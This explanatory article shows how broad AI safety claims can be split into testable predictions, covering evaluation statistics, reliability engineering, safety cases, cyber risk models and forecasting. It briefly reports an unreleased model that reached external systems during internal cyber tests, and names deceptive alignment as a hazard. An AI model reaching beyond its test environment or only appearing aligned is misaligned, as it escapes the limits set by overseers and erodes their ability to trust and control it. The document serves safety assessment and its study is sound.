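# Breaking AI safety claims into predictions that can be checked

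## Why can "this model will not cause a catastrophe" not be tested directly?

Decomposition, in AI safety, means breaking a broad claim about how safe an AI system is into narrower predictions that people can check against events. Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), must decide whether to release each new model. A decision to release rests on a claim such as "releasing this model will not lead to a catastrophe". This top-level claim is the one that matters most to people outside the company, but no experiment can settle it, which is why it needs to be decomposed.

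### How a release decision works

The decision is based on model evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Developers usually run them before release. An evaluator may count how many requests on a fixed list of harmful ones the model answers, set it a task such as breaking into a practice computer network, or measure how much better novices do at a laboratory task with the model's help than without it.

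Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. For models at that level, Anthropic plans filters on dangerous exchanges, access controls, continual attempts to break its own safeguards, and tighter security. Under the procedure OpenAI described in April 2025, staff write one report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and another on how well the safeguards work. An internal advisory group reviews both, judges the remaining risk, and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

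An evaluation can show that a model is below a threshold, but this does not test the top-level claim that the model will not cause a catastrophe. Somebody still has to argue that a model below the threshold will not cause one. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the developer has to justify the thresholds in a safety case as well as show that the model stays under them.

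It has also become harder to determine which capability level a model has reached. Anthropic's original policy tied each level to required safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an account by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In a February 2026 update, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The July 2026 version of the policy has no fixed list of evaluations for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, because Anthropic could not yet specify them in detail.

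### Why nobody can run the experiment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Such an event ought to be very rare. As an example of what a developer might commit to showing, Buhl and colleagues use a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. If a developer releases a model and a year passes without disaster, that hardly helps anyone tell whether the yearly risk is one in ten million or one in a hundred, because a year without disaster is almost equally likely in both cases.

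No one can repeat a release under the same conditions either. The users, attackers and rival models will have changed by the next release, and so will the model itself. Someone also has to decide whether to release the model before people use it, when some of the tools they will connect to it do not yet exist.

Direct testing is also impermissible, because no developer may let a model assist a real attack to find out whether the attack would succeed. Evaluators use harmless stand-ins instead, but even these tests can affect systems outside the test environment. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

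Failure on a stand-in test also doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that the testers may not have found the right way to draw the ability out, whereas a success proves it is there. Their example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common kind of memory error) in a security benchmark. When other researchers gave it better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly.

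### What a clean record can show

Some failures are frequent and mild enough to count, and for these a simple piece of statistics fixes how much a clean record is worth. Let p be the chance that any one use of the model ends in failure, and suppose that p is the same for every use and that the uses are independent. The chance that n uses all pass is then (1 − p)^n. Now look for the failure rate at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty piece of luck:

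(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n uses without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.1 in 100 is therefore the bound after 300 such uses, and lowering it to 1 in a million takes about three million.

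*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to tests of harmful behaviour. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets in Kaur's survey has 2,100. The table shows the upper bound on the failure rate that a run with no failures supports, and the chance that a model with a given true failure rate would still produce such a run.

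| Clean uses | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Chance of a clean run if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 59.4% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 12.2% | 81.1% | 97.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | under 0.1% | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 36.8% |

Such tests can catch common harms, so Kaur argues against dismissing them. If a model misbehaves once in a hundred uses, 299 prompts are enough to catch it at least once with 95% probability. Rare harms are harder to rule out, and they can still occur often in a large service. At a failure rate of one in a million, a service that handles a hundred million conversations a day would produce a hundred failures a day. Testing directly for the illustrative target of Buhl and colleagues, one in ten million per year, would require about thirty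 million years of deployment without a catastrophe.

The derivation also relies on two assumptions that real tests seldom meet. The first is that the tested uses are representative, because a model that never fails on one kind of prompt may still fail often on another. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic. Actual attackers' prompts may be more similar to the test prompts, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

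The uses also have to be independent, but test writers often produce families of prompts by rewording a template. If each family has 25 prompts and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, a standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so three million prompts provide about as much information as 880,000 independent ones. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial.

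### Lessons from software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers faced the same problem more than thirty years ago. For the most critical equipment in civil aircraft, the usual requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of a thousand aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years.

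*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, calculates how long it would take to demonstrate life-critical reliability by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission has a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Running a test until the first failure would therefore take, on average, 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with ten thousand copies. Even then, a single failure is too little data for a firm estimate. The paper also considers whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one experimental program, the fitted curve reached the required level only after 23 fixes, and finding the last of those bugs would alone take about 340,000 years.

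A long run without failure is very weak evidence that a system will survive a much longer period. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives a formula for an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure thus has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, a 50% chance of surviving the next thousand, and about a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million.

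They concede that total ignorance is an unrealistic starting point, so they also asked what an observer would have to believe before the test to conclude, after a thousand hours without a failure, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million. In one worked example, the observer must already put that chance at 46%, so the test adds only four percentage points. To be very confident at the end, an observer must be nearly as confident at the start, for reasons other than the test.

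Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found the basic message still valid. They denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit, because how far the evidence reaches depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and the doubt had moved to whether the test set-up and the means of recognising a wrong result were trustworthy. Language models are in much the same position. Putting three million prompts to a model just takes computing time. It is much harder to know that the prompts resemble the uses that could end in disaster, and that whoever or whatever grades the answers would notice a dangerous one.

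### Testing the argument and testing the forecaster

When a safety claim can't be tested directly, confidence in it can come from two main sources, both of which Littlewood and Strigini examined in 1993. An engineer can measure the parts of a system and calculate the reliability of the whole from a model of how they fit together, or can point to the record of the method that produced the system. For AI, the corresponding choices are to test the parts of the safety argument, or to test the person or method that makes the predictions.

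Testing the argument means finding and checking the narrower statements, or sub-claims, that the top-level claim depends on. Not all of them can be checked simply. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) went through the system cards (the safety documents that accompany a release) of two commercial models. They found 56 safety claims in the areas they studied, 29 of which could be tested by prompting the model. Checking each part separately can also mislead, because parts can fail together. Butler and Finelli imagine several versions of a program that check one another, each failing about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two will almost never fail at once. But they could fail together once in ten million hours, which is hundreds of times more often than independence implies, and a century of testing would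 probably not reveal the problem.

Testing the forecaster is difficult because there are too few cases. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put its expected chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). That chance is 92% after ten successes in a row, and it takes 998 to reach 99.9%. The cases must also resemble the new one, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity for software.

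Forecasters of ordinary events can build up longer records, which we can judge using calibration and scoring rules. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about nine in ten of the events they give a 90% probability occur. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who gives every day the yearly average chance of rain is calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be dry. A scoring rule grades each forecast once the outcome is known. The best-known one, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not.

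The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters expect their best (lowest) score when they state the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 90% likely and says so expects a score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Claiming certainty raises the expected score to 0.10, and hedging at 70% raises it to 0.13.

Scoring forecasts of the top-level claim would achieve little. One forecaster might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a hundred and another at one in a million. If nothing happens, the first scores 0.0001 and the second practically zero. A single miss on an everyday question would outweigh that difference, and the second forecaster gets the better score whether or not the risk was really that low. If the catastrophe does happen, the scores are still close, at 0.98 and 1.00.

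A useful record therefore has to come from sub-predictions, which are sub-claims stated as forecasts, each with a probability or rate, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether it came true. For example, a forecaster might give a 90% chance that, in the month after release, outside reviewers will find the model helping with a cyberattack in fewer than one in ten thousand sampled conversations. The result bears on a step in the safety argument and also adds to the forecaster's record. The same result can weaken the argument and improve the record. A forecaster who had given that sub-claim only a 10% chance would get an excellent score of 0.01 if it proved false, while the argument for release would lose one of its supporting claims.

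## How is a safety claim broken into predictions that can be checked?

Suppose a developer claims that its new model will not be decisive in a cyberattack costing more than $10 billion in the first year after release. One way to find the sub-claims is to write out the argument for the claim and identify the assumptions it depends on. Another is to follow an attack from start to finish and make an estimate for each step. Forecasters have also tried asking experts which future events would change their minds.

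### Writing out the argument

Engineers in other industries have long used safety cases for this purpose. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal ones to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, according to Buhl and colleagues, developers in fields such as energy and transport mostly assured safety by following fixed design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that developers could follow the rules without thinking hard about whether their systems were safe. With a safety case, reviewers treat a system as unsafe until the developer gives them a convincing argument that it is safe.

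A safety case needs an objective and a scope as well as an argument and evidence. The objective might be to keep a risk below a stated number, and the scope is the conditions under which the argument holds. The scope matters for AI because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. In the example from Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year of improvement in the tools and prompts people use with the model, and for some further training. Once the real improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

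Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, gave AI developers a procedure for finding the sub-claims. They modelled it on older engineering methods for listing the ways a machine can fail. It has six steps:

1. Define the system and the decision. The system includes everything the developer plans to deploy, from the copies of the model to the staff who review flagged outputs.
2. List the unacceptable outcomes. The vague promise of "no catastrophe" becomes a set of concrete statements, for example that the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) will not leave the company's servers.
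3. Justify the assumptions about the setting, such as that outsiders cannot steal the weights.
4. Divide the system into subsystems. One of these might be an AI agent together with the filter that monitors its outputs.
5. Argue that each subsystem is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Argue that the subsystems are also unlikely to cause one by interacting.

The developer has to show that the chance of a catastrophe over a fixed period stays below a limit. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example. They draw the claims as a tree that runs from the top-level claim down to the evidence, and a developer can attach a probability to each claim.

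The last two steps take the most work. In them, a developer can argue that the model cannot cause the harm, that controls would prevent it, that the model can be trusted to behave well, or, for very advanced systems, that trustworthy AI advisers judge the model safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments roughly in that order as models became more capable.

Even the simplest of them, inability, contains several sub-claims. For the cyber claim, a red team (specialists who play the attacker) would first draw up plans for using the model in such an attack. They would then choose harmless stand-in tasks, picked so that a model that fails the tasks could not carry out the plans. The developer can conclude that the model lacks the ability only if all of these hold:

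- the model fails the tasks, even after extra training aimed at them;
- such training reliably brings out the abilities a model has;
- failing the tasks really does mean that the model could not carry out the plans;
- the model will not gain the ability while it is in use;
- the red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking of plans.

Testing can settle the first of these. The last is much harder to justify, because no red team will think of everything.

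Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work in safety engineering and law at the University of York, object that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the method behind it. Their main complaint is that AI researchers have mostly described cases that a developer writes after training to justify a release, whereas engineers in other industries start the safety case when development starts and maintain it until the system is retired. In aviation, they argue, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only a small part of the argument. They also point to a published template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for predictions to check, because the missing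 argument would contain the untested assumptions.

In their example, the top-level claim that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact branches into two hazards: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under each hazard they list measures taken during development, at deployment and afterwards. The list includes sub-claims that release tests would miss, such as whether the developer changed the training to limit a dangerous ability. An auditor can easily check whether the developer took such a step, but it is harder to find out how much it lowered the risk. The criticism is also less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who mention that work on a safety case sometimes starts before the system exists.

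### Following an attack from start to finish

In a risk model, the parts of the claim are events, arranged in the order in which they would happen. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a general method for building such models at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They regard it as a complement to safety cases, since a developer can use a risk estimate as evidence in one. A companion paper applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack: Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each of the nine models has the same basic equation:

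expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The first step is to choose the scenarios. The SaferAI team's lists of attackers, targets and types of attack gave 560 possible combinations, so the team kept nine that were realistic, historically common and likely to be affected by AI. In one, a mid-level criminal group attacks small companies with ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays.

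Next, the team splits the chance of success into stages an attacker must complete, using a public catalogue of 14 attacker aims. They keep splitting until an expert can estimate each part, and they leave out stages the attack doesn't need. Murray and colleagues warn in the methodology paper that splitting too finely can reduce accuracy. Experts may each imagine a different route through the attack, and their combined estimates may then not match any attack that could happen.

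The third step is to estimate a baseline, the risk if attackers had no useful AI. The estimate comes from incident reports, case studies and historical rates, and an outside specialist reviews each model. To test this review, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it was only one trial with one reviewer.

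To estimate uplift, the extra success that attackers gain from AI, the team then needed an indicator of how capable a model is. They chose two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), each with 40 tasks. Cybench uses exercises from hacking contests, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. For each quantity in the risk model, experts looked at about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they estimated what the quantity would be if attackers had full use of an AI model and that task were the hardest it could solve. The ransomware scenario has ten such quantities, so each expert made 50 estimates, discussed them with the others, and revised them. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay in that range.

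The last step combines the estimates in a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked quantities in which the probabilities for each depend on the quantities that feed into it. If an attack has stages s₁ to sₙ and the AI model has benchmark score B, the chance of success is

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

where P(s₂ | s₁, B) means the chance of completing the second stage given that the attacker has completed the first. If an attacker can get through a stage by either of two independent methods, with chances a and b, the chance for that stage is a + b − ab. A computer repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges and calculates the damage each time. The output is a spread of possible yearly damage for each level of AI capability.

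The estimates are based on little expert evidence. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the cyber study. Nine took part, and they covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. Where the humans and the AI estimated the same scenario, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiply, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the AI's.

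The modelled risk was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios when attackers had the best AI of October 2025. The drop in the other two is partly an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline did, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which seems right.

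The cyber models leave out a developer's safeguards and any improvement in defences, which both matter particularly for the $10 billion claim. Because the models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, they don't test whether the safeguards work. Murray and colleagues suggest that later versions could multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. Murray and colleagues also expect the damage per attack to include rare, extreme losses, such as those from a $10 billion attack, that experts find hard to account for when they estimate an average.

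The method produces predictions that could turn out wrong. One of the SaferAI models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, criminal groups will carry out many more attacks in which they both steal and lock up a victim's data. Murray and colleagues expect the increase to be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. They also hope to register predictions before controlled trials that compare people working with and without AI. Crime statistics are harder to interpret than trials because AI and criminal tactics are changing at the same time. But if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and damage stayed flat, some part of the model would need correcting.

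### Asking what would change an expert's mind

The Forecasting Research Institute started instead from people's existing beliefs about a distant catastrophe. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), its researchers interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters (generalists with a proven record on short-range questions). Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a world population below 5,000, by 2100. They then named an event, at least 10% likely by around 2030, that would raise their estimate a lot. Assuming that event had happened, they named another for a later date, and usually a third. The result is a conditional tree, in which each event changes the probability of what follows.

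The interviews produced ideas that were too vague to score, and a team of writers turned them into 75 forecasting questions. One interviewee suggested an AI accident that kills more than 100 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The writers added a deadline of 2050, required the financial damage to occur within one year, and excluded accidents that later analyses blame entirely on human error or malice. For each question, they considered how it might resolve incorrectly, whether anyone could settle it in practice, and how much a forecaster would have to keep in mind. They also changed thresholds that made one answer almost certain.

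Eight superforecasters then rated the questions by their value of information, which is how far learning the answer to one question is expected to change a forecast on another. Call the event c and the catastrophe U. The forecaster states P(U), the chance of the event P(c), and P(U | c), the chance of catastrophe if the event happens. The chance of catastrophe if it does not happen, P(U | not c), follows from these. The formula is

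VOI = P(c) × D[P(U | c), P(U)] + P(not c) × D[P(U | not c), P(U)]

Here D measures how far the forecast moves from its old value p to a new value q:

D[q, p] = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

It is zero if the forecast does not change and grows as the forecast moves further. Someone who already thinks catastrophe very unlikely has little uncertainty to remove, so McCaslin and colleagues divide the result by the value of learning for certain whether U will happen, which is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer should remove on average.

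One of the eight forecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.1%. The same forecaster gave a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would be keeping large numbers of people from their money, from voting or from moving freely. If that happened, the forecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10%, and if it did not, the estimate would fall to about 0.05%. With these numbers, the formula gives 25% of the maximum score. An event with a 20% chance of happening that would only double the same forecaster's estimate scores about 1.3%.

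Questions from the interviews resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold resolving in the same period. If the two sets were equally informative, a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in forty. For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the statistical evidence was weaker.

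Both ratios come from seven or eight people, and the comparison favoured the interview questions. It used 13 of the 75, and most of those 13 had done well in an earlier round of quick ratings, largely by the same forecasters. The popular questions were never meant to be informative about extinction. The forecaster in the example above also accounted for most of the average score for the top-rated 2030 question. The study is decent evidence that asking experts directly for informative questions helps, but the figure of nine could easily change with a larger group.

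Even that top-rated question was expected to remove only 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 experts who were more worried about AI. For them, the 2030 questions averaged 0.6% and the later ones 5.9%. The most informative question for this group, at 15%, was whether the world would still lack a highly capable AI system that passes alignment tests by 2070. Answers that arrive decades from now can't help a company decide whether to release a model this month.

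It can also be unclear whether an answer should raise or lower the estimated risk. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the study online, a reader asked why the experts thought extinction more likely after a warning event, since one might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. In a related project with many of the same people, the concerned participants had said that warnings involving many deaths or heavy damage would lower their estimates.

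### Turning a sub-claim into a sub-prediction

All of these methods could contribute to the list of sub-claims behind the invented cyber claim. To keep the example simple, suppose that the developer ends up with three barriers between a serious attempt and a disaster:

- the model lacks the ability to make the decisive contribution;
- safeguards block the attacker's requests;
- the developer notices the misuse in time to stop it.

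A serious attempt means that a skilled group tries to use the model in an attack that causes more than $10 billion in damage. The model is decisive if the damage would have stayed below that figure without it. Given a serious attempt, each barrier has a 10% chance of failing. For the first barrier, this means a 10% chance that the model has the ability despite its test results. The attack can succeed through the model only if all three barriers fail, and the probability of that depends on whether they tend to fail together.

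"Safeguards block the attacker's requests" is still too vague to score. The table turns it into a sub-prediction, with invented numbers.

| What to settle | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Outside testers get usable help with requests that the safeguards should block |
| Population | 200 requests that the developer has never seen, put to the version of the model due for release |
| Time window | The four weeks before release |
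| Measurement | The prediction is true if no more than four of the 200 requests succeed, with up to two hours of attempts at each |
| Judge | Two security specialists from outside the company, with a third to settle disagreements |
| Probability | 80% that the prediction comes true |
| Effect on the top-level claim | If true, the chance that this barrier fails drops from 10% to 7.5%; if false, it rises to 20% |

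The last row is easy to leave out, but without it a developer could explain away a bad result. It also lets readers check the forecaster's consistency, because the estimates after each outcome, weighted by the probability of that outcome, must average to the starting estimate. Here they do: 0.8 × 7.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 10%. By the formula for the value of information, the test should remove just under 4% of the uncertainty about whether the safeguards would fail. The reduction is small because the outside testers are only a rough substitute for a determined attacker. A tougher test, with more skilled testers and more time, would justify a bigger change in the estimate.

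### What can be checked, and when

Some sub-claims can be tested before release, others depend on what real users do, and a few can never be checked by observation. All three barriers involve sub-claims of each kind.

| Barrier | Before release | Only after release | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | Whether it fails stand-in tasks after extra training | Whether users' new tools bring out abilities that the testers missed | Whether it would have succeeded in a real attack that nobody attempted |
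| Safeguards block the requests | How often outside testers get past them | How often the developer catches real users getting past them | How many users got past them without leaving any sign |
| The developer notices misuse in time | How quickly staff find misuse that testers have planted | How long staff took to stop the real cases they found | How quickly they would have found an attack unlike any that occurred |

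Developers can use only the first column when deciding whether to release a model. They can use the second after release to decide whether to tighten safeguards or withdraw the model, if someone collects the data. Collecting it is difficult in cybersecurity. When Murray and colleagues looked for baseline figures, they found that attackers seldom publish anything about their failures and that victims can report only the attacks they have detected. Some trials are not feasible at all, such as a realistic test of how much AI helps the most capable states spy on their usual targets.

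The word "decisive" in the top-level claim is hard to check, even after a major attack. Investigators might recover the attackers' conversations with the model and establish exactly what help it gave. They would still have to estimate the damage without that help, because nobody can rerun the attack without the model.

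## How do the parts add up, and what if they fail together?

The right way to combine a developer's probabilities for the sub-claims into one for the top-level claim depends on how the argument uses the sub-claims and whether they tend to fail together. If every sub-claim has to be true, a tendency to fail together makes the top-level claim more likely to hold. If one working barrier is enough to prevent disaster, the same tendency makes disaster more likely, by a factor of up to a hundred in the cyber example.

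### When every sub-claim must hold

Suppose an argument fails if any one of its ten sub-claims is false, and each sub-claim is 99% likely to be true. If the sub-claims are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%.

A reader who doesn't want to assume independence can still put limits on the answer. Let F₁ to Fₙ be the events that the individual sub-claims are false. Then

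P(at least one is false) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ)

The probability that at least one sub-claim is false is no higher than the sum of their individual probabilities of being false. This is called the union bound. It holds because the sum counts every way for the argument to fail at least once, and counts cases where several sub-claims are false together more than once. If ten sub-claims each have a 1% chance of being false, the probability that all ten are true is at least 90%, however they depend on one another. It is exactly 90% if no two are ever false at once, and 99% if all ten are false in exactly the same circumstances. It can't be higher than 99%, because an argument that needs every sub-claim can't be more likely to hold than its weakest one.

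Mathematicians call these limits the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet. For n sub-claims with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they are

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all true) ≤ the smallest of p₁, …, pₙ

The answer under independence is only 0.4 percentage points above the lower limit, so anyone who assumes independence here is taking little risk.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby offered the lower limit as a rule for safety cases. They define doubt as 1 minus confidence. Under the rule, the doubt in a claim is at most the sum of the doubts in its sub-claims. They describe this "sum of doubts" as sound but often highly conservative.

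Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried the rule on part of a cyber safety case. The claim was that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It rested on three sub-claims, about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the model down, and on four supporting assumptions. With illustrative confidences of 60% to 90% in each of these seven parts, the doubts added up to more than 100%, so the rule gave a confidence of zero. Multiplying the confidences gave 17%. To reach 95% by either method, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every part, and this was only a fragment of a much larger case. Barrett and colleagues write that adding the doubts assumes independence, but this method is the union bound, which holds without that assumption.

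They also point out that each added sub-claim lowers the overall score, so a thorough safety case tends to score lower than a less detailed one. The thorough case isn't necessarily weaker, because the same doubts apply to the less detailed case but are left out of its calculation. This is a good reason not to compare two developers by their overall scores.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either method for general use, because both made confidence in the top-level claim very low, almost regardless of the shape of the argument. They kept multiplication for chains in which each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Detection, revision and shutdown form such a chain. Multiplying the confidences in those three steps (48%, 81% and 56%) gives 22%, and the calculation is exact even if the steps depend on one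 another.

### When one barrier is enough

In the cyber example, the three barriers are the model's lack of ability, the safeguards and the developer's monitoring, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

The Fréchet bounds also apply to failures, where they are far apart. The chance that all three barriers fail could be anywhere from zero, if at least one barrier always holds, to 10%, if they always fail together and so protect no better than one. The table gives the chance that each argument holds.

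| How failures are related | Ten sub-claims at 99%, all needed | Three barriers that each fail 10% of the time, one needed |
|---|---|---|
| They never all coincide, and in the ten-claim case no two do | 90% | 100% |
| They are independent | 90.4% | 99.9% |
| They always coincide | 99% | 90% |

When the same failures tend to happen together rather than separately, there are more situations in which nothing fails. That helps a safety argument that any single failure would defeat, but it hurts one that relies on several barriers, because that argument is in danger only when failures coincide.

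A more realistic estimate for the barriers lies between the extremes. Suppose a model that has the ability can also help attackers disguise their requests, so the safeguards fail 30% of the time when the ability is there. Attackers who can get past the safeguards are probably also good at avoiding notice, so suppose detection then fails half the time. The chance that all three barriers fail is 10% × 30% × 50%, or 1.5%. That is fifteen times the chance under independence, even though each barrier still fails 10% of the time overall.

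The same problem arises when several lines of evidence support one claim. Bloomfield and Rushby try several ways of combining three sub-claims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%.

| How the sub-claims support the main claim | Rule | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must hold, and nobody knows how they depend on one another | 1 minus the sum of doubts | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | Product of confidences | 61% |
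| Each covers its own equal share of the risk | Average | 85% |
| The strongest already covers everything the others do | Highest confidence | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | 1 minus the product of doubts | 99.7% |

The choice of rule matters much more here than a few points of accuracy in the inputs. The last rule is tempting for a developer who has many tests supporting the same conclusion, but it holds only if the tests are independent. With two lines of evidence that each give 49% confidence, it produces 74%, but the true figure could be anything from 49% to 98%.

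To guard against this, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by their confidence that the evidence is diverse and independent. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate automated analysis gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%, but if the assessor is only 90% sure that they are independent, the figure falls to 89.5%. This seems too harsh, since testing alone gave 95%. If, at worst, the second method adds nothing, then averaging 99.5% and 95% with weights of 90% and 10% gives about 99%. The remaining doubt is still nearly twice what it would be if independence were certain.

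Averaging can hide a bad sub-claim. For example, nineteen sub-claims at 99% and one at 10% average about 95%. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers should reject such an argument on logical grounds before anyone does the arithmetic.

### Common causes

When a single condition makes several parts fail together, engineers call it a common cause. In 2011, a tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant disabled almost all the emergency generators, which were meant to back one another up. Each generator might have been very reliable in other circumstances.

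The simplest way to model a common cause is the beta factor, which the engineer Karl Fleming introduced for nuclear reactors in 1975. If each of n components fails with probability q, a share β of that probability comes from causes that disable all of them at once. The rest comes from causes that affect one component at a time. The chance that everything fails is then roughly

P(all n fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ

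The formula gives the results below for the cyber example, with q at 10%. The last column adds a fourth barrier as good as the others.

| β | Chance that all three barriers fail | With a fourth barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

A fourth barrier cuts the risk tenfold if the barriers have no common cause of failure. If 10% of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause (a β of 10%), adding the fourth makes almost no difference, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from that cause. For industrial hardware, engineers often use a β between about 1% and 10%, based on records of equipment that has failed in service. AI developers have no comparable record for their safeguards, so any β for an AI system is a judgement.

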